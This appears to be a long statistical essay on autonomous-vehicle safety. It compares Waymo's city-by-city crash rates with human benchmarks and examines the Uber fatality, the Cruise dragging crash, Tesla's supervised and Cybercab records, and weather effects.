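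| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Across the first three cities, Waymo's highest crash rate was 1.4 times its lowest. For human drivers, the ratio was 1.9. Waymo's variation could be due to chance, since its results would differ at least this much about 40% of the time even if its cars had the same true rate in all three cities.

Much of the difference in "percent safer" between the two cities therefore comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco was 35%. It would have been 66% if the city's human drivers had crashed as often as Phoenix's, and 54% if Waymo had matched its own Phoenix crash rate.

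Los Angeles is a fair test of whether the crash rate in earlier cities predicts the rate in a new one, because nearly all of Waymo's miles there in this period date from 2024. By the end of 2023, Waymo had had 17 such crashes in 9.8 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, or 1.73 per million. At that rate, it would have had about nine in Los Angeles in 2024, but it had six.

### San Francisco's benchmark

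Reporting rules explain some of the variation in human crash rates. Arizona drivers had to report crashes with more than $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Phoenix's police records should include more minor crashes. Streetsblog USA suggested that San Francisco's small reduction might reflect inconsistent reporting to the police.

Injury crashes are a good check because the damage thresholds affect them less. Human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.27 in San Francisco, so the large difference between the two cities' overall human crash rates almost disappears. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% below the human rate in Phoenix, 75% below in San Francisco and 78% below in Los Angeles. These results come from only 14 Waymo crashes, but they give no sign that the cars did much worse in San Francisco.

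The state thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles drivers had twice as many reported non-injury crashes per mile as San Francisco drivers under the same threshold. Local police practice may differ, or minor crashes may really be more common in Los Angeles.

The human mileage estimates are also a weak point. In 2024 the federal estimate rose 29% in San Francisco, where the number of crashes fell slightly, and fell 18% in Phoenix, where the number barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting. If the San Francisco estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction there in 2024 would have been 46% instead of 31%.

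In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. This differs from Teoh and colleagues' result, again because of the benchmark. They used human data for the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County. In March 2025, Waymo began weighting its benchmarks by where its cars drive (Waymo, 2025).

Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's latest human injury benchmark would be 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the rates Teoh and colleagues found. In San Francisco it would be 4.56, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. If Waymo applied the correction to the 1.27 rate, its reduction in San Francisco would be 64%. The weighted benchmark is probably fairer, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

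### Austin's two crashes

The Austin result is too uncertain to be useful. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The low end is 87% below the human rate, and the high end is nearly four times the human rate. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

Even a record with no crashes would not have settled the question, because average human drivers would have about one chance in seven of covering that distance without a police-reported crash. Two crashes are also compatible with Waymo's earlier record. At its crash rate in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2023, its cars would have had two or more crashes in Austin about 25% of the time.

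Waymo's crash rate in Austin is 3% above the rate for human drivers in the paper's text, but 4% above it in the press-release version in Carrier Management. The difference seems to come from rounding, because the published rates give 3.4% and the underlying counts give 3.6%.

### The five cities by June 2026

Waymo's later figures cover much more driving and add Atlanta, where its cars have driven since 2025 (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). The next table covers crashes with any reported injury. Its crash counts and 95% ranges are calculated from the mileage and rates Waymo published.

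| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% range) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |

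Across the five cities, Waymo's highest injury rate is 1.7 times its lowest, while the human benchmarks vary by a factor of 3.4. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate appeared to match that of human drivers over the first 555,000 miles. Once the cars had driven nearly 40 times as far, Austin had the lowest Waymo injury rate of the five cities. The two comparisons count different crashes, but the change shows that the first 555,000 miles provided little evidence about Waymo's safety there.

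Phoenix was the first city, so its record is a natural starting point for forecasting the others. The table below compares the actual numbers of injury crashes with the two forecasts.

| City | Forecast from Phoenix's Waymo rate | Forecast from Phoenix's 71% reduction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 47 | 160 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| Austin | 12 | 20 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 16 | 7 |

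Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix predicts its crash rate in other cities better than its percentage advantage over human drivers in Phoenix does, except in Los Angeles. This test uses hindsight, since all the figures run to June 2026, but it suggests that the crash rate carries over better to new cities. A plausible reason is that the percentage also depends on how dangerously people drive in each city and how the benchmark accounts for its streets.

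Los Angeles is a partial exception, with a Waymo injury rate about 50% above the company's Phoenix rate. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one of 40 comparisons. However, one such gap is less surprising among five cities, and the five rates together are still compatible with a single underlying rate.

Smaller samples still give unstable results. An early Waymo update showed 94% fewer airbag crashes in Austin than the benchmark. At that mileage, this must mean a single crash. The reduction was 84% in December 2025, after four crashes, and 90% in June 2026, after five.

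### Two outside analyses

ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* reports a tally of federal data by the firm IT Asset Management. Phoenix had 3.43 reported collisions per million miles, while San Francisco, Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles each had more than five. The firm evidently counted every reported collision, including trivial ones, so its ranking differs from one based on injury rates. Los Angeles had the lowest collision rate of those four cities but has the highest injury rate.

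Fewer minor collisions in traffic probably explain much of why Phoenix's crash rate is lower. Teoh and colleagues judged 33% of the reported robotaxi crashes in Phoenix at least possibly reportable to the police, compared with 19% in San Francisco and 13% in Los Angeles.

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) examines how an insurer should price liability coverage for a robotaxi fleet in a city where it has never driven. Insurers have long used credibility theory for similar problems. For a city with some record of its own, the estimated rate is *Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate of all cities), where *Z* is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises as the city accumulates miles, and it is higher if cities differ a lot from one another.

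Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The weights on local experience ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even in these cities the model relied more on the shared record. That fits the small differences in Waymo's rates between cities. The mileage is approximate because Jang interpolated it from Waymo's cumulative totals.

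Combining data from the cities also predicted crashes much better than modeling each city separately. But the test left out one city at a time, and a model that uses no data from other cities has almost no basis for predicting the missing one, so it was easy to beat.

With data from only four cities, the forecast for a fifth depends largely on how much the forecaster assumes cities can differ. In Jang's model, the logarithm of a city's crash rate varies around the average with a standard deviation *τ*. If *τ* is 0.5, a new city's rate will usually fall within a factor of 2.7 of the average. If *τ* is 1, the factor is 7. Jang's first assumption about *τ* gave ranges spanning several orders of magnitude for hypothetical new cities, so Jang adopted a tighter one.

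Jang also trained a model to measure how similar cities are, using features such as intersections, population density and past crashes, so that the forecast for Miami could give more weight to data from cities that resemble it. Jang estimates that it would take about 12 cities to detect whether this improves the forecasts.

### More crashes in Los Angeles, fewer per mile

The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The cars drove about 5.0 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and 32.7 million in 2025. Crashes rose 3.2-fold and miles 6.5-fold, so the rate fell from about 13.7 to 6.7 crashes per million miles. The 2024 rate may be somewhat too high if the count includes crashes with a safety driver in the car.

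Waymo's cars drove another 29.2 million miles in the first half of 2026. The 186 crashes cover a longer period, and therefore more miles, so the rate must be below 6.4 crashes per million miles. According to the L.A. Times, 82 of the crashes happened while the Waymo was stopped.

The newspaper also reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but it does not state the area. Waymo's cars drove 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so a rate of 57 per million there would mean eight crashes. If the figure is for Los Angeles, most of the improvement is due to the very small sample in 2023.

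Some of the later decline may also come from the federal reporting change of June 2025. The injury-crash rate has improved much less. Waymo's injury-crash reduction in Los Angeles was 62% in the early update, 64% in December 2025 and 65% in June 2026. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly as new miles are added, but Waymo's injury rate for the first half of 2026 alone was 0.82 per million miles, only slightly below the 0.90 recorded up to the end of 2025.

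### What else changed with each launch

Before Waymo runs driverless cars in a new city, it maps the streets and tests the cars with safety drivers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of self-driving technology, describes simulation, structured road trials and expansion in stages, with numerical performance thresholds at each stage. Because the published rates measure how well the cars drive after local preparation, they don't show how the same software would have performed without it.

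In Austin, Waymo began with a small area and expanded it as results came in. This caution is sensible, but it affects the statistics. If the cars do badly in one district, Waymo can keep them out or delay expanding, so most miles accumulate where the cars drive well. A good average then partly reflects how well Waymo judges where its cars are ready to drive.

Some evidence suggests that expanding the service area did not raise Waymo's crash rate. By June 2026, Waymo had connected its service areas around San Francisco Bay and added airport trips. In an update quoted by CleanTechnica, the company said that "consistency of safety performance" stood out. Its San Francisco injury rate was 0.77 per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.48 in the following six months.

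Newer software is a further complication. Phoenix's record includes miles from 2020, while most of Austin's date from 2025 and 2026. Better software could therefore have hidden the effect of harder streets in Austin. Comparing the cities over the same months removes most of this problem. Subtracting Waymo's December 2025 totals from its June 2026 totals gives these injury rates for the first half of 2026:

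- Phoenix had 12 injury crashes in 23.5 million miles, or 0.51 per million.
- San Francisco had 14 in 28.9 million, or 0.48 per million.
- Los Angeles had 24 in 29.2 million, or 0.82 per million.
- Austin had four in 10.3 million, or 0.39 per million.

Austin's crash rate still does not look higher than those of the older cities, though four crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.11 to 0.99. The subtraction assumes Waymo did not revise its earlier crash records.

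Waymo may also have chosen easier cities first. Phoenix, where it started, has wide streets and dry weather, but its second city, San Francisco, has dense, hilly streets that are harder to drive. Austin may have been easier than it seems, since Jang considers its downtown similar to Phoenix's in street grid, traffic signals and pedestrian patterns.

The objection is stronger for weather, given the lack of snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that they are likely "quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where they are allowed to operate today.

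### Where the mileage is still too small

Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix predicted its rates in San Francisco and Austin well, and its rate in Los Angeles roughly. This is good evidence that its record can be used to forecast ordinary crashes in another large, mostly snow-free American city that Waymo has prepared for. It doesn't help predict behaviour that rarely causes a collision, such as illegally passing stopped school buses, which happened in Austin.

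In Atlanta, Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers. Even the top of the 95% range for their rate there, 1.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 74% below the human benchmark. But 1.67 is also more than twice Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, so the cars could still have injury crashes much more often in Atlanta than elsewhere.

Measuring serious-injury crash rates takes more driving. Over the distance Waymo drove in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 or 11 serious-injury crashes, and Waymo had none. Waymo also had none in Austin, where average human drivers would have had about 3.6 over the same distance and only a 3% chance of having none. Waymo had none in Atlanta either, but the mileage calculation showed that this is still weak evidence.

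Waymo has published no crash rates for the cities that opened in 2026. Its latest analysis covers only the five areas in the table, although its service now reaches 15 cities. A Waymo car in Dallas was involved in a crash that killed a pedestrian in August 2026, but Waymo did not appear to be at fault, according to the L.A. Times. One crash without a mileage figure cannot show whether Dallas has a higher crash rate than the older cities.

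Leaving out a new city avoids a misleading rate, but it also keeps any early problems out of the company's combined results. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from those results because they had too few miles. Atlanta had no reported crashes then and Mountain View had two, neither with an injury, so the exclusion did not make Waymo's results look better. Outsiders could check for a bad start in a future city only if the company also published that city's early miles and crashes.

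Other companies' expansions are even harder to judge. Cruise had five driverless crashes in Austin that Teoh and colleagues considered at least possibly reportable, and Zoox has had 18 reported crashes in California in 2026. Neither count includes the mileage needed to calculate a comparable crash rate for a city. Tesla's Austin service uses a different system from Waymo's, so Waymo's results there can't substitute for Tesla's.

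Crash records from a new city can provide a useful warning well before the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. If the human benchmark is three injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars crash at their usual rate, about 3 million miles should normally be enough to show that they do better than human drivers. Detecting that Waymo's own injury crash rate has doubled takes about 15 million miles, over which the cars would have about 20 injury crashes instead of the usual 10 or so. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 15.8 million miles in Austin by the end of March 2026, a year after the commercial launch there.

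## What followed the records of Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's early crash rates predicted its later ones fairly well. The records of Uber, Cruise and Tesla are harder to use this way, because each company reduced human supervision before its record could show how the cars would perform without it. Uber cut the number of people watching each test car, Cruise opened a driverless service to all of San Francisco, and Tesla moved from owner-supervised cars to robotaxis. Within five months of those decisions at Uber and Cruise, an Uber car killed a pedestrian and a Cruise car badly injured one.

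### Uber's record before March 2018

In early March 2017, drivers in Uber's test cars in Arizona had to take over about once a mile. Anand describes an internal report for one week of testing in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. The cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on Scottsdale Road, a straight street with several lanes, and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University. Uber also counted "bad experiences", such as braking hard enough to startle a passenger. The cars had one about every 2 miles on Scottsdale Road and every 7 miles on the loop.

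A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, and its cars had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) compared this with Waymo's average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The ratio is about 430, but the companies counted different things. Uber's interventions could include handing the car back to the driver at the end of a trip, whereas Waymo left out routine disengagements, which it said numbered "many thousands" a year. If Waymo had 10,000 of them in the 636,000 miles it reported for 2016, it disengaged about once every 64 miles, and the true ratio may have been closer to five than to 430.

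Uber's crash record looked much better. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. A count of only the crashes that Uber's cars had caused would therefore have given little reason for concern.

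SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) describes an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, sent to executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. He complained that cars in the fleet had suffered damage on almost half the days in February, and that a collision every 15,000 miles was too many. Damage on half the days comes to about 14 cases a month, but the NTSB's list averages two, so Miller must have counted damage that the list omits. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several accidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

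Meanwhile, in October 2017, Uber had begun putting one person in each test car instead of two, although some employees objected, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). The company hoped to launch a service in Arizona by the end of 2018. Arizona did not require companies to release data on how their cars performed, and its officials did not intervene.

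### Why Uber's car did not brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car driving itself at about 44 miles per hour killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have left plenty of time to stop. The table shows how the software classified her, based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

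| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
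| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

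The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in speed. It had programmed the car to wait one second before braking while the car checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the car did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

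The one-second delay probably mattered a great deal. When the emergency began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact, and it needed about 68 feet to stop at the braking force police thought possible on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her even if it had braked immediately, but at a much lower speed.

Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the cars brake violently. Hard braking also counted as a "bad experience" in its internal reports. The delay would have reduced the number of bad experiences recorded while making the car less able to avoid a real collision. The NTSB does not suggest that Uber added the delay to improve that number.

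Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

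The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. Uber's cameras could have revealed such behaviour, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in late 2017, so her record showed no sign of a problem.

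### What Uber's record could have told

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every loop was complete. Human drivers average about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the absence of a death was no evidence that the cars were safe. More loops would not have protected a person crossing mid-block, because the software had no rule for people who did that.

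The intervention record was still a general warning that the car, which needed help every 13 miles, depended on an alert person. Uber removed one of the two people on board without making sure the other was paying attention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Anand in 2017 that Uber would need "far better performance" before it could take its safety drivers out.

But Uber's record could not have predicted a death or how it would happen. In California in 2016, Bosch disengaged more than once a mile and Tesla about once every three miles, and neither killed anyone in the few hundred miles it drove. A high intervention rate was normal for an immature programme. It became dangerous at Uber because the company drove many miles with one distracted operator and a rule against hard braking.

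### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Cruise had driven a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Compared with human ride-hail drivers there, Cruise (2023) claimed 54% fewer collisions, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. On 27 September, five days before the crash that ended its driverless service, Cruise raised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74% in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023). The new figures covered the same million miles, so they did not reflect better driving. If Cruise's own collision count stayed the same, the estimated human collision rate must have risen by about 31%.

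The human benchmark came from a study by researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech of 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Its strengths were that the drivers did the same job in the same city as Cruise's vehicles and that the data did not depend on police reports. But Cruise and General Motors supported the study, and Cruise itself judged which vehicle had contributed most to each of its collisions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reached the opposite result with a similar benchmark.

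Cruise's million miles were weak evidence about injuries. By the company's own account, its cars had one collision with a reported injury, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area, 1.27, is well inside that range. Cruise conceded that its record was at an early stage statistically, but also called it "compelling evidence" that such cars were beginning to make roads safer.

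The record also contained no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a person, the situation that would matter most. Five of Cruise's 36 collisions involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle, but in all five the person came into contact with a stationary Cruise car. Nobody could tell from the record what a Cruise car would do after hitting someone.

### The complaints and the approval

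Until August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco and at limited hours. In December 2022 it had applied to the California Public Utilities Commission to expand the service (Cruise, 2022). The city government asked the commission to refuse, writing in January 2023 that Cruise's cars had stopped without warning in travel lanes, blocking traffic and public transport, and had driven into active emergency scenes, including some where firefighters were working. On 10 August the commission voted three to one to let both Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers throughout the city at all hours.

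The problems the city complained about did not show up in Cruise's collision figures. The complaints were still evidence of how the cars behaved in abnormal situations, such as the October crash. They were an imprecise warning of that crash, because the car did its worst damage by moving, while the city had mostly objected to cars that stayed stopped.

### The crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, about one car length ahead of it, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi slowed slightly, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

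After a collision or fault, a driverless car is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being parked out of the way of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a light knock on the side, because a car left in a travel lane can cause another crash, but the car must not move at all if there may be a person under it.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the software moved the car. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that, before the impact, the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the vehicle that hit her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, she then fell out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the left wheel ran over her. The software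 classified the frontal impact as a side collision and began to pull over. It also miscalculated the car's position and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where even the software's own logic did not require it to pull over. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them as part of a person.

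Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the car could have avoided the first impact in several ways but was not programmed to recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit someone. The criticism seems fair, since many careful drivers would slow down on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car beside them. The dragging is easier to judge, because the paper points out that Cruise could have prevented it by making the car wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

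When Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, it estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). If that estimate is right, Cruise had a 90% to 99% chance of driving its first million miles without such a crash, so its clean record over that distance was to be expected. By late October it had driven up to 5 million driverless miles (GM Authority, 2024), over which the chance of at least one such crash was 5% to 39%. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would average one every two and a half to 25 weeks.

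The crash was alarming because the software did something that almost no human driver would do, and would have done it again in the same circumstances. It did not by itself show that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers implies about one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, so a fleet with one such crash over that distance would be about average.

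### What Cruise told the regulators

Separately from the crash itself, people at Cruise failed to disclose fully what had happened. The company met officials from several agencies the next morning, when more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Electrek (2024). Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part. Fortune (2024) adds that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

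The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. In its report, quoted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), the professor who had commented on Uber's figures, noted that both Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

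The suspension was partly a response to the omission, so it is an imperfect measure of how dangerous the cars were. A company with the same software and franker managers might have kept its permits after a recall. The omission also shows a weakness in crash records that companies write themselves. Mentioning the dragging would not have changed the crash rate, because a database would count one injury crash either way. But a reader who knew only that the car had stopped would have missed the software fault, which was the most useful fact for predicting what other Cruise cars would do. Smith notes that Cruise did describe the dragging in a later report to NHTSA.

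### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the driving. By then, Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its Level 2 system, far more than any robotaxi fleet had covered, but they had been responsible for watching the road throughout.

Suppose the software on its own would crash *h* times per mile, and the person supervising it prevents a share *d* of those crashes. The supervised crash rate is then *h*(1 − *d*). To predict the driverless rate, an analyst has to divide the supervised rate by (1 − *d*), and the answer depends enormously on *d*. For a hypothetical fleet that crashes once per 5 million supervised miles, the possibilities include these:

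| Share of crashes the human prevents | Crash rate without the human |
|---|---|
| 90% | One per 500,000 miles |
| 99% | One per 50,000 miles |
| 99.9% | One per 5,000 miles |

All three rows fit the same supervised record. Another billion supervised miles would make the estimated rate of one per 5 million more precise but leave *d* as uncertain as before. A company can try to estimate *d* by simulation, as Waymo did with its takeovers in California, but outsiders cannot check the result.

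Customers also choose when to use the system. Many probably switch it off in heavy rain or at a junction where it has failed before, so the record contains too little driving in the conditions where the software is weakest. A robotaxi has to handle whatever conditions it meets on a trip, or stop and ask for help.

Supervised miles are still useful for finding rare hazards, which engineers can then study in the logs. But some faults stay hidden because the safety driver steps in first. Cruise's pull-over fault would almost certainly have been one of them, since a safety driver would have kept the car stopped after it hit someone. Cruise would probably not have seen the dragging while safety drivers were on board, however far it drove.

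Miles driven with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat are harder to classify. They resemble driverless miles because nobody is at the wheel, but the monitor may be able to intervene. The monitor's *d* is probably above zero but lower than an attentive driver's. If a company pools these miles with miles driven without a monitor, the combined crash rate is unlikely to be correct for either.

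### Tesla's crash filings and missing mileage

Tesla reports its robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA, but the filings do not include mileage. Anyone calculating a crash rate must therefore estimate the distance driven, for instance from fleet size or company remarks.

A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty that adds. Suppose a fleet reports 10 crashes, and outsiders think it has driven between 500,000 and 1 million miles. Its rate is then between 10 and 20 crashes per million miles. Chance widens that range to about 5 to 37, because a fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 4.8 to 18.4 crashes over the same distance could plausibly record 10. Waymo's unfiltered rate in the IIHS study was 7.4 per million miles, so the fleet's rate could be somewhat lower than Waymo's or five times as high.

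Tesla could resolve much of this with fairly little data. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, about 920,000 miles without a monitor or an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's cars do at least as well as average drivers there. A verified record of that length would be better evidence of how the cars drive alone than the billions of supervised miles.

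### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat robotaxis that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation, dated the same day, that covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to examine the process and technical data Tesla used to certify that the car meets federal safety standards. Crashes did not prompt the investigation, so it is not evidence that the cars drive badly.

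US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need advance approval. Tesla says the Cybercab complies with every federal standard that applies to it, and NHTSA will consider how far that claim depends on Tesla's view that some standards do not apply. A company whose vehicle does not comply can ask for an exemption, which comes with an annual cap of 2,500 vehicles. According to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, Lars Moravy, who heads engineering at Tesla, has said that this cap would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, does not think any reasonable interpretation of the standards supports Tesla's claim.

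The missing controls matter both to the legal dispute and to the separate question of how well the Cybercab drives. Nobody in a Cybercab can take the wheel if the software fails, as a person in a Model Y can, so its driving record won't benefit from that safeguard. The Cybercab is also a new vehicle, and Waymo's disengagement rate quadrupled in the year Waymo introduced a new vehicle. The record of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis may turn out to be a good guide to the Cybercab, but Tesla would need results from the Cybercab itself to show that.

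### Cases that people know because they went wrong

Uber and Cruise became standard examples because their cars hurt people. Cruise's case shows that a serious failure can follow a favourable record, but not how often this happens, because companies with equally favourable records and no serious failure are studied much less.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 fleets have strong records and 20 have weak ones, and that four of the strong fleets and three of the weak ones go on to have a serious failure. The record was informative, because 5% of the strong fleets failed, compared with 15% of the weak ones. Someone who studied only the failures would miss this difference and might conclude that records are useless, since most of the failures followed a strong record.

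The same problem affects warnings. Journalists published Miller's email because an Uber car killed someone five days after he sent it. Managers at other companies may well have written similar emails without a fatal crash following, and few of those would become public. Without knowing how many such emails exist, nobody can say how much more likely a fatal crash is after a manager writes one.

A fair test would list every company that reached a given stage, such as removing its safety drivers, note each one's record on that date, and follow them all for the same distance. Waymo would be on that list, with a strong record and crash rates that stayed low. But the list would be very short. California had issued driverless testing permits to only six of the companies active in June 2026. Even if none of the six ever had a serious failure, the true failure rate for companies like them could be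 as high as 39%.

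## Floods, winter weather and a city-wide power cut

Waymo achieved its low crash rates mostly on dry streets. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones, two happened on wet roads and none on snow or ice. Waymo doesn't publish mileage by weather, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate on wet roads. If 5% of the cars' 50 million miles were on wet roads, the rate there would be 0.8 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.3 on dry roads. If 1% were, the wet-road rate would be 4 per million miles, about three times the dry-road rate.

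Human drivers in the same areas had 4.9% of their crashes on wet roads. If Waymo drove the same share of its miles on wet roads as people did, its wet-road crash rate was about 80% below theirs. If its share was a fifth as large, the two rates were equal. Waymo's share was probably smaller, since more than half its miles were in Phoenix, which gets very little rain.

Dry weather can't explain much of Waymo's overall advantage. Removing every wet-road crash from the human record, but none of the miles, would lower the human rate only from 4.06 to 3.86 crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate would then be 67% below the human rate instead of 68%.

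### Darkness, dusk and turns

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched accidents of automated cars with similar accidents of human-driven cars and found that the automated cars did badly at dawn and dusk and in turns. They had no mileage data, so they could only compare how each group's accidents were spread across conditions.

Suppose a fleet crashes 70% less often than human drivers in daylight and 40% less often at dusk. Its ratio of dusk crashes to daylight crashes would be twice that of human drivers. A study of crashes alone would find only this doubling, although the fleet is safer than human drivers in both conditions.

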